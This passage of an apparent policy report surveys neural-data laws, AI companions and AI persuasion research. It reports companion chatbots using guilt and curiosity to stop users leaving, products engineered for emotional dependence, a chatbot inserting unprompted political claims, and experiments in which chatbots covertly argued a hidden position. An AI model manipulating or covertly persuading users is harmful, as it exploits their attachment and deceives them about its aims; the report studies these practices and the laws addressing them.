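More laws may follow. Legislators in six states introduced nine bills on neural data in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). There is no federal statute on neural data, but the Federal Trade Commission can already use its general powers against unfair or deceptive uses of it, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. These powers help only if the agency chooses to use them.

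### UNESCO, the United Nations and the OECD

UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in 2025 that is non-binding but goes further than the state laws. Horiuchi explains that it applies the same ethical principles to neural data and any other data that allow inferences about mental states, and that UNESCO asks governments to consider treating both as sensitive. It also addresses companies that require access to such data in exchange for a service, and advertisers who use the data to target people without consent. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) warns of a similar danger in treating neural data as property. If people own and can sell their brain data, employers and insurers may come to expect them to sell.

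The UN Secretary-General's report, presented to the General Assembly on 15 October 2026, focuses on police and courts. Prosecutors might one day use recordings from a gaming headset as evidence, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you* (2026). The UN report recommends a ban on coercive and abusive uses of neurotechnology. It also objects to treating brain signals as direct proof of what someone thought or whether they told the truth, and the limits of current decoders support that objection.

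The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published its paper in the same month, based on a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. LaCasse reports that the firms treat "inferred data", such as an AI model's conclusion about someone's emotions, as separate from the signals. Nearly all of the firms had dealt with medical device regulators and almost none with data protection authorities. But in Chile, the medical regulator found it had no jurisdiction. The OECD's analysts advise against a single set of rules for every product and want governments to clarify how existing law classifies neural data.

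### Whether the existing rights are enough

Critics of neurorights mostly accept that people have an interest in mental privacy, but they deny that it needs a new right. Belisario and colleagues compare the proposal to claiming that new weapons change the content of the right to life. Raz's view that an old right can justify new duties supports their position. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre objects on tactical grounds, telling Spichak that asking for a new right concedes that the old ones do not apply, which gives companies "a kind of a free pass" until the new one is established. She would test the existing rights in court first.

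The critics also fear rights inflation, in which each new human right makes all of them count for less. The international lawyer Philip Alston raised this problem in 1984 in *Conjuring Up New Human Rights*, where he proposed quality control for new rights. He argued that a new right should reflect a fundamentally important value, add something to existing human rights law, be able to win very broad international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. He also wanted governments and experts to examine a proposal before the UN General Assembly proclaimed it.

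Ienca and Andorno knew of Alston's test and thought their proposals could pass it. Mental privacy plainly concerns something important, and a ban on taking brain data without consent is fairly precise, but it is harder to show that mental privacy adds anything to the right to privacy. The right to free will meets the test less well, because philosophers disagree about what free will is, and a company could not easily tell which of its products would violate the right. In 2022, the criminal law scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz accused the campaign of promoting rights inflation and of treating the brain as if it were the whole person.

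Defenders answer that existing rights date from a time when nobody could record a thought. Treaties protect homes and letters by name, but the Neurorights Foundation examined seven human rights treaties and found their protection of brain data inadequate. Courts have seldom had to decide what would violate freedom of thought. A judge could extend these rights, as the German court did in 1983, or refuse to, as New York's did in 1902. With an explicit rule, companies know in advance what they may not do, and some regulator has the job of enforcing it. Alegre's plan also needs a plaintiff who knows that a company has misused their data and can afford to sue, and she herself says that taking a technology company to court is very hard.

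Both sides are right about different legal systems. A new constitutional right adds little in a country whose judges readily apply broad guarantees, as Chile's seem to. Naming neural data in a statute helps more in a state without a general privacy law, where residents may otherwise have no law to rely on. Such a statute also avoids most of the objection about rights inflation, because it adds no new human right. Even Ienca now says he is agnostic about whether to add new rights or reinterpret old ones.

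### Reading minds without reading brains

The most damaging objection concerns the second half of the forecast, that companies would learn about people's minds by recording their brains. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because AI can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He develops the point in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026). In 2012 the *New York Times* described how the American retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. Researchers have since inferred mental illness from social media posts, and a review of 327 studies found that personal data can reveal politics, religion, health and much else.

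Such inferences undermine consent, since people who agree to share a shopping list do not know what a company will conclude from it. They also undermine special protection for sensitive data, because a company can deduce sensitive facts from data the law treats as ordinary. The German census judges made a similar point about "unimportant" data.

The accuracy of these methods is easy to exaggerate. Solove cites research in which Facebook "likes" predicted drug use with 65% accuracy and political party with 85%. Those figures are how often a model, given one person from each group, could pick out the drug user or the Democrat, and guessing would have been right half the time. Horiuchi describes a study in which two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. On average, the estimates correlated at 0.29 with the people's own answers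 to a questionnaire, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in those answers.

But a company does not need much accuracy to profit. An advertiser with millions of users gains if its guesses about them are slightly better than chance, and it already has their posts and purchases. To get brain data, it would have to persuade each user to wear a headset, and inferring mood from headset data is also uncertain. Companies today therefore infer people's mental states mainly from ordinary data, which the state laws on neural data do not cover.

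The forecasters had some chance to notice this, since the Target story and the Facebook study both appeared before the proposals of 2017. California's legislators clearly did notice, because they wrote an exception for it. The forecast was right about the interest but, so far, mostly wrong about the means. It could still become more accurate as implants improve, because brain signals may one day reveal thoughts that a person has never expressed in words or behaviour, which shopping records cannot. Laws on neural data also cost companies little while the market is small, and Collingridge would have advised passing them before it grows.

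### Rules triggered by inference from any source

Some researchers would change what the law protects. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, use the term "cognitive biometrics" for a wider class of data that reveal mental states. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, also chairs a committee studying mental privacy for the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states. Muñoz, writing in The Transmitter, wants rules that depend on how people use neural data, partly out of concern for neuroscientists, who must share recordings between states with different definitions.

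Horiuchi's version is the most detailed. He would regulate mental-state inference, meaning any attempt to deduce thoughts, moods or intentions from data, whatever the source. His rules apply when three conditions hold. Technology must produce or shape some output, such as a score or an alert. Someone must present or use that output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or decides. The output must also be linkable to an identifiable person. A heart-rate reading alone does not meet these conditions, but it can once software labels it as anxiety.

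A model's output may be false, so Horiuchi avoids the phrase "mental data", which suggests that the model has extracted a fact from someone's head. A person can lose a job over a false score, while an accurate one can expose a secret or reveal a weakness to a manipulator. He therefore wants separate duties for the two dangers. Under them, a test proven accurate still couldn't be used in secret, and one that doesn't work couldn't be used even with consent.

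Horiuchi's main example is an employer who receives a score that classifies an applicant as emotionally unstable. The score might come from a wearable brain sensor or from the applicant's old posts. Most neural data laws give special protection only to the sensor-based score, but Horiuchi's rules treat both alike. If the employer obtained the score secretly, the practice would be presumptively unlawful because it concerns a highly sensitive trait and affects a major decision. The same would be true if the employer disclosed the test but applicants who refused it lost their chance at the job. If applicants could choose an ordinary interview instead, the employer could use the score under strict conditions, including independent review, evidence that the test works for hiring, and a human reviewer with the power to disregard the score.

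The source of the data would still matter in some cases. Invasive sensors or continuous monitoring bring extra duties. A device that responds to its inferences by acting on the brain without consent would be presumptively unlawful.

Horiuchi acknowledges that nobody has tested his thresholds. His rules would also require much more work from a regulator than a law on brain sensors. An inspector can see whether an employer issues headsets, but must study a company's software and how managers use it to learn whether an "engagement score" is really a judgement about mood. AB 1883 partly tests the idea because it bans emotional inference from any source, though only at work and only by AI. Secret use will be hard to detect under either approach, as it is with genetic discrimination. Horiuchi proposes letting works councils and regulators examine an employer's decisions in aggregate, where they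 may find patterns that no single applicant could see.

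## Emotional attachment to AI companions

Tens of millions of people talk to AI companions, which are AI systems that makers design, or users adopt, for a continuing emotional relationship. Some users become attached to their companion, meaning they seek closeness to it and feel distress when they are separated from it or lose it.

People have an interest in not having their capacity to bond used against them. This is different from an interest in staying unattached to machines. A widower who enjoys talking to an AI companion every evening may be better off for it. But a company exploits his attachment if it uses it to keep him talking when he wants to go to bed, or to sell him things he would otherwise refuse.

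### Weizenbaum's warning

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who later sat on the American committee that proposed fair information practices, described a program called ELIZA. It picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned them into open-ended questions, much as some psychotherapists do. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, though she knew that no person was replying.

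Weizenbaum wrote in a 1966 article that his program ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and added, "A certain danger lurks there." Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that even brief contact with such a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* quotes this remark in its account of today's AI companions. Weizenbaum also objected to psychiatrists' proposals to let similar programs treat patients, and argued that computers should not do some jobs even if they could.

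Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, so "delusional" was probably the wrong word for her. In experiments in the 1990s, people treated two voices from one computer as two individuals even though they knew they were dealing with a machine. Telling people that they are talking to a machine may therefore not prevent a bond, because the bond does not depend on believing otherwise. Several of the first laws on AI companions rely on such notices.

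Weizenbaum was right about the human tendency to become emotionally attached to computers, decades before anyone built a large business on it. But he worried mainly about therapy and about scientists who thought of people as machines, not about companies that would charge a monthly fee for affection. He also gave no date and named no product, so nobody could have scored his warning for accuracy.

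### How companies create attachment and profit from it

An AI companion answers at once, never tires of its user and may remember what the user said last month. Some products also simulate typing or use language that sounds vulnerable. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Columbia law professor Clare Huntington writes that companies design companions to mimic human interaction and encourage people to see them as human. She reports that Character.AI, which is popular with young people, had more than 20 million users, and that Replika, an app for adults, had 30 million accounts. In one study she cites, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

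Designers can make a companion harmful without intending to. If a company compares two versions by how long people keep talking, it will tend to keep the one that people find harder to leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists optimising for this kind of measure among the likely causes of harm, and notes that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users in China, explicitly optimised it for engagement. The paper also distinguishes between what people want now and what they want to want. A smoker who is trying to quit may still ask for a cigarette, and a product built to satisfy immediate wishes will supply it.

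Knox and colleagues describe several traits that might follow. Human relationships end or fade for ordinary reasons, but an AI companion can persist indefinitely, so the user has to choose to end the relationship. Replika users have described guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. Messages that describe the companion as hurt or afraid can make this worse. The paper presents its causal links as hypotheses for others to test, and draws some of its examples from science fiction.

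Figueroa calls the AI companion business "affection as a service". Companies charge for subscriptions and in-app extras, and he cites one man who spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend. Figueroa is most concerned about advertising in intimate conversations, where users do not expect a sales pitch. He would ban it unless the company discloses it.

How a companion company makes money affects how it profits from users' attachment. A company that sells advertising gains from every extra hour of use. A company that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind each message, so it may not want long conversations, but it still gains if customers feel unable to cancel. Rules that limit only the time people spend with a companion would not stop companies from exploiting attachment to keep them subscribed.

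### Experiments on goodbyes and on daily use

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by the Harvard psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the departing user and collected 1,200 responses to its goodbyes from popular apps. About 37% of the responses used an emotionally manipulative tactic. Some aroused curiosity by hinting that there was more to tell, while others appealed to guilt with lines such as "I exist solely for you." One app, built to improve wellbeing, produced no such responses, so companies can evidently avoid them.

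The team then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased how much people engaged after saying goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral reply. Because people usually leave almost at once after a neutral reply, even an increase that large can be small in absolute terms. More importantly, people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This fits the definition of exploitation fairly well, since the company gains attention that the user had just decided to stop giving.

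In the same experiments, people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it, especially when the message was needy or coercive. Competition might therefore discourage the crudest tactics, but it would do less to discourage those that users don't notice. Because the participants were talking to a companion in an experiment, the results show that a tactic can delay a user's departure, but not that it creates attachment.

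In a four-week randomised trial in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned them to nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

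The assigned conditions had modest, mixed effects. At typical levels of use, people who spoke to the chatbot became less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded among the heaviest users. People assigned to personal conversations ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable by the end, regardless of group.

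The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the link between heavy use and loneliness may arise because lonely people talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and it tested a general assistant instead of a product sold as a friend.

In a larger set of trials with 3,532 participants, posted in December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal workings to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. Participants found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing. After a month, people showed signs of continuing to want the companion, but their psychological and social health had not measurably improved. This is the pattern one would expect if a product were exploiting attachment, though a lack of benefit is not the same as harm.

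Surveys of chatbot use suggest how many young people might be affected. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reports a June study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In an earlier survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Neither survey shows how many of these users were emotionally attached to a chatbot or worse off.

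### The benefits, and who should judge them

Companions can also relieve loneliness. In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. That figure is self-reported and has no comparison group, but ignoring it when designing a ban would be reckless.

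New York's Office for the Aging gives AI companions to older people for free. According to Huntington, the programme began with 900 devices and became permanent, with $700,000 in the state budget, and users have reported good experiences. She adds that therapists are scarce and that companions may help people who are learning a language or are neurodivergent. These benefits are compatible with the results on goodbyes, because a product can make someone less lonely and still use guilt to keep her from logging off.

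*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) objects to treating attachment itself as a symptom. It argues that regulators, companies and clinicians presume that people who value a relationship with an AI system are confused, then take any disagreement as further evidence of this. Many such users, including many neurodivergent ones, know what they are talking to. Some would otherwise have no one to talk to. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, affecting an estimated 800,000 users, commentators treated the protests as proof of unhealthy dependence instead of asking what people had lost.

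Bye and Kuhlmann draw a useful comparison with addictive drugs. Most patients who take even a potent drug do not become dependent, so doctors assess each patient instead of assuming that all of them are compromised. Bye and Kuhlmann also cite experiments, including one from 2026, which suggest that humanlike features lead people to trust a system too much in some contexts but not in others.

Their argument is strong against a rule that forbids attachment or requires a company to keep correcting a user's view of her own relationship, but much weaker against a rule about the company's conduct. They accept that firms engineer attachment for commercial reasons and that this can exploit people. A ban on companions making users feel guilty for leaving does not imply that anyone is deluded. It lets users stay if they want to and respects their judgement when they say goodbye.

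### Family law or product liability

Existing law covers parts of the problem. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, courts can compensate people for injuries, and states license therapists. But a user who knows that her companion is software may not have been deceived, and one who has only become isolated has no injury that most courts would recognise. Professional rules don't apply to a product that nobody has licensed as a therapist, even if people use it as one.

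Huntington argues that lawmakers should borrow from family law because it already deals with attachment and the vulnerability that comes with it. Family law gives the state reason to support relationships that help people flourish and to limit abuse and neglect, which it often does by correcting an imbalance of power. Users of AI companions face such an imbalance because, as Huntington told Columbia's magazine, their relationship is really with a technology company.

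A regulator would ask whether users can leave easily, whether the company makes clear that the companion's empathy is simulated, and whether the company has safeguards against coercive intimacy and excessive reliance. Companies that market companions for therapy might need something like a licence.

Huntington does not want the law to treat chatbots as spouses or children. The analogy to family law is also limited, because that law generally lets adults stay in relationships that other people think are bad for them. It therefore supports protecting children from AI companions better than it supports restricting adults' choices. Events since have largely supported Huntington's expectations that the public would accept rules for minors more readily and that states would be more promising than Congress.

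Product liability is the main alternative. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has shown that courts have repeatedly adapted it to new technologies by holding manufacturers liable for harm they could foresee. It needs no new statute, and a lawsuit can force a company to reveal how it designed the product. But it applies after someone has been hurt, and the plaintiff must show that the design was defective and caused a serious injury. A person who spent two lonely years and much of his savings on a companion would struggle to meet that test. Huntington would keep product liability but have courts consider the continuing emotional relationship.

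### The Character.AI suits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with a companion modelled on a television character. She argued that the company had designed a dangerous product, failed to warn families about it and used deceptive practices. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had ties to the company. Other families brought similar suits, including one from Texas over a teenager whose companion had reportedly expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

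In May 2025 the Florida judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech.

She never had to make a final ruling on either point. On 7 January 2026, about fifteen months after Garcia filed her complaint, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, as Figueroa records. The settlement also covered families' suits in Texas, Colorado and New York, and the parties did not disclose its terms. It spared the families the risk of losing but left other users without a precedent to rely on. The company had already changed its product, after announcing in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from conversations with its chatbots.

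Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement and thereby encouraged his dependence. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Florida had already brought its own case. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's case to guide other plaintiffs and show legislators what to prohibit, whether the state wins or loses.

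The eight states are relying on general clauses in consumer protection statutes. If the courts accept their arguments, existing law will have covered more of the problem than it seemed to in 2024. But the private suits have mostly concerned a death or another grave injury. Even if the families won completely, that would not establish that the law forbids a company to exploit an attachment when the user survives and loses only time, money or friends.

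### Early companion laws

Legislators moved quickly after the suits began. China and several American states, including Utah, now have rules on chatbots or AI companions. The five sets of rules compared here, from New York, California and China, differ most in how they treat adults.

| Rules | In force | Whom they cover | Main provisions on companions | Protection for adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
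| New York, article 47 | 5 November 2025 | All users | Notice that the companion is not human; response to suicidal statements | Notice and crisis response only |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties to known minors | Notice where someone could be misled; suicide protocol; break reminders for minors | Notice and crisis response only |
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | The general public | Ban on engineering emotional dependence | Yes |
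| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Users under 18 | Ban on twelve "unsafe" features | None |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Users under 18 | Measures to prevent romantic talk, encouragement of emotional reliance and other conduct | Only if a company applies the children's rules to everyone |

New York's first law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours, though the opening notice is not required more than once a day, according to Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026). The other main duty is to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service, according to New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Neither provision forbids a company from exploiting a user's attachment.

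California's SB 243 also describes emotional attachment accurately but regulates mostly disclosure. Its text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. An analysis in California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) says the bill addressed the risk of emotional manipulation. StateScoop reported that an earlier version would have required companies to avoid addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards. The enacted text omits that requirement, but it lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

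Huntington thinks such laws address the smaller danger, that people might mistake a chatbot for a human. He sees a larger danger in people becoming attached to it as they would to a human. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew she was talking to a program, so she would have learned nothing new from a notice every three hours.

China went further by prohibiting providers from engineering emotional dependence in its Interim Measures on humanlike AI services, according to Bye and Kuhlmann. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 applied to services for the general public and added rules for minors and older people. It barred providers from making it a design goal to replace human contact or induce dependence. Providers also had to remind people to take a break after two hours and let them leave easily, which would rule out many of the goodbyes De Freitas collected.

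The Chinese rules also have a drawback. Bye and Kuhlmann report that major platforms responded by removing companion functions altogether, which cut millions of people off from their past conversations. Companies may drop these functions if they cannot tell where warmth ends and engineered dependence begins.

The newer laws in California and New York name specific conduct but protect only children. California's SB 1119 is called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. Its text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding based on their relationship, or discouraging breaks. A companion may not ask for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. By default, the company must switch off long-term memory and push notifications and limit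 a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. A parent with a linked account can change these settings.

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is broader in some respects than California's law. It covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, except for narrow uses such as customer service (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It bans output that suggests a personal relationship with a child, unprompted questions about the child's feelings, and any use of personal matters that the child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. It also bans flattery of any kind, whereas California restricts only excessive or disproportionate praise.

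Enforcement differs too. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. In California a harmed child or a parent can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm must involve "serious emotional distress", which might be hard to prove for a child who had only become withdrawn.

The lag depends on the starting point. XiaoIce's developers described their engagement target in 2020, about six years before China's ban. The 2025 study of goodbyes, which documented the tactics much more clearly, came about a year before the ban. The lag continues for adults in New York and California, because no rule in the table gives them a remedy against a companion that uses guilt to keep them talking.

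### Free speech and age checks

Companion laws regulate what chatbots say, so they are open to a First Amendment challenge. New York's ban on "personal opinions" is an obvious target. Under it, a fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot which of two poems it prefers may not get a direct answer after 1 January. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

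Supporters can reply that the laws regulate the design of a commercial product, as the Florida judge was willing to assume in Garcia's case. This reply works better for some provisions than for others. Asking a child to buy something to keep a friend resembles an unfair sales practice, which states have long been able to prohibit, while offering an opinion about a poem does not. A legislature that wanted its law to survive would do well to focus on conduct that uses the bond to benefit the company.

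Age limits create a separate privacy problem. To exempt adults, a company must find out who is an adult, so people who want to discuss an illness or their sex life in private may have to prove their age. New York tries to reduce the intrusion by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and normally to delete the information immediately. California lets companies rely on age signals from a phone's operating system or app store, or skip the age check and apply most of the children's protections to everybody.

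Courts have recently become more willing to accept age checks. The Supreme Court upheld them for pornography sites in 2025, and a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in June 2026 over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, criticise both decisions and blame the second on a moral panic. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the trade group NetChoice challenged a New York law on children's social media in November 2026. None of these cases concerns AI companions, and the pornography ruling is a weak guide because states may keep sexual material from children but have no established power to keep them from flattery.

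A bill published by the Illinois General Assembly suggests a way to protect adults without overriding their choices. It would forbid AI companions to produce unsolicited messages of loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user tries to leave, unless an adult user has specifically switched the feature on. Companies would need to confirm the age only of users who switch it on. Users might also find the feature harder to switch off than on, since it works by making people reluctant to leave.

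## Persuasion by AI systems

A chatbot that can keep someone talking can also try to change what that person believes or buys. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was blatant, but a company could steer its users more subtly by having its chatbot stress some arguments and leave out others.

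People have an interest in knowing when someone is trying to change their minds, and in being able to judge the attempt on its merits. This is narrower than an interest in avoiding persuasion altogether, because persuasion can help people. For example, a patient with a false belief about a medicine gains if a chatbot talks her out of it.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Open persuasion offers reasons and does not hide its aim. Deception creates a false belief, either about the subject or about who is speaking and why. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it. A shop's chatbot that describes a mattress accurately is persuading. If it invents a customer review, it is deceiving. If it waits until a customer says she is exhausted and then warns her that she could lose her job if she sleeps badly, it is manipulating her, even if the warning is true.

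The law barely restricts persuasion that is done openly. It punishes deception mainly where money is at stake, through rules on fraud and false advertising, and does not punish most political lies. It deals with manipulation piecemeal. For example, courts can set aside a contract obtained through undue influence, and EU consumer law forbids sellers from harassing or coercing customers.

Covert persuasion is harder to classify. If a company secretly tells its chatbot to favour a tax policy, and the chatbot uses only sound arguments, it deceives users about its purpose but not about tax. Users might have discounted the same arguments from a lobbyist. Unlike the audience for Vicary's subliminal messages, they would read every word, but they wouldn't know that the company wanted to persuade them.

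### Why the law leaves argument alone

Listeners can reject an argument, and other people can answer it. Louis Brandeis, who had helped invent the American right to privacy, relied on the second point as a Supreme Court justice. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), he wrote that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech. There is also a danger that a government able to ban arguments for being too convincing would start with those of its critics.

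These reasons assume that other people can hear the argument. A newspaper's opponents can read its editorials and reply, but nobody else sees what a chatbot tells a user in private. A political campaign needs thousands of canvassers to reach a large city, and they get tired, go off script and sometimes talk to the press. A company can give a chatbot one instruction and have it argue with millions of people individually, at any hour. If a chatbot's argument is wrong, this privacy and scale make it less likely that someone will correct it.

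### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Many people feared that AI would persuade by using each person's data to tailor its message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them.

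Personalisation added less than half a point on average. A model's instructions and training mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques that rely on moral values or sympathetic questions did worse than that basic instruction.

The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Larger models were more persuasive, but using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. A law that restricted only the largest companies would therefore miss many persuasive systems, and a law against political profiling would do little about the main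 source of persuasive power.

Chatting with a model moved opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message the model had written. Across more than 466,000 fact-checked claims, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

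The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a human debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

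The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. This weakens one of the usual reasons for leaving argument unregulated, since people cannot reject a false claim that they don't recognise.

AI also changed what people did with their money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

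Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants had also agreed to paid conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long discussing policy with a chatbot.

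### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

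Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the covert arguments would have changed support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although there was a small detectable effect on the three-question attitude scale.

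One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention. The researchers had chosen the subject because it relates to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, they also added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen because too few people were encountering the arguments.

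Rarity explains only part of the difference, because even the people who received the covert arguments were persuaded far less than those who had the open conversation. The covert passages about basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of their effect may also have worn off before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the covert arguments was about two-fifths as large as that of the open conversation. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign when openings occurred.

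Some users also noticed the persuasion. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more often and at greater length, but more users would then notice and might leave.

A common fear is that a company will use chatbots to secretly change the opinions of millions of people. This fear assumes that covert persuasion can be as strong as open persuasion, which it was not in this experiment. Most AI persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation changes someone's mind, but a forecaster also needs to know how often such conversations occur. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

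Even a 1-point change could decide a close election, and the experiment does not rule out stronger covert persuasion. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and deliberately kept them restrained, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

AI systems may have more opportunities to persuade people about shopping than about politics. A user who asks which washing machine to buy expects a long answer and will probably act on it soon. A company that secretly favours whoever pays it could influence her choice without changing the subject. The basic income experiment did not test this kind of persuasion, so its reassuring result should not be extended to product advice.

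### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

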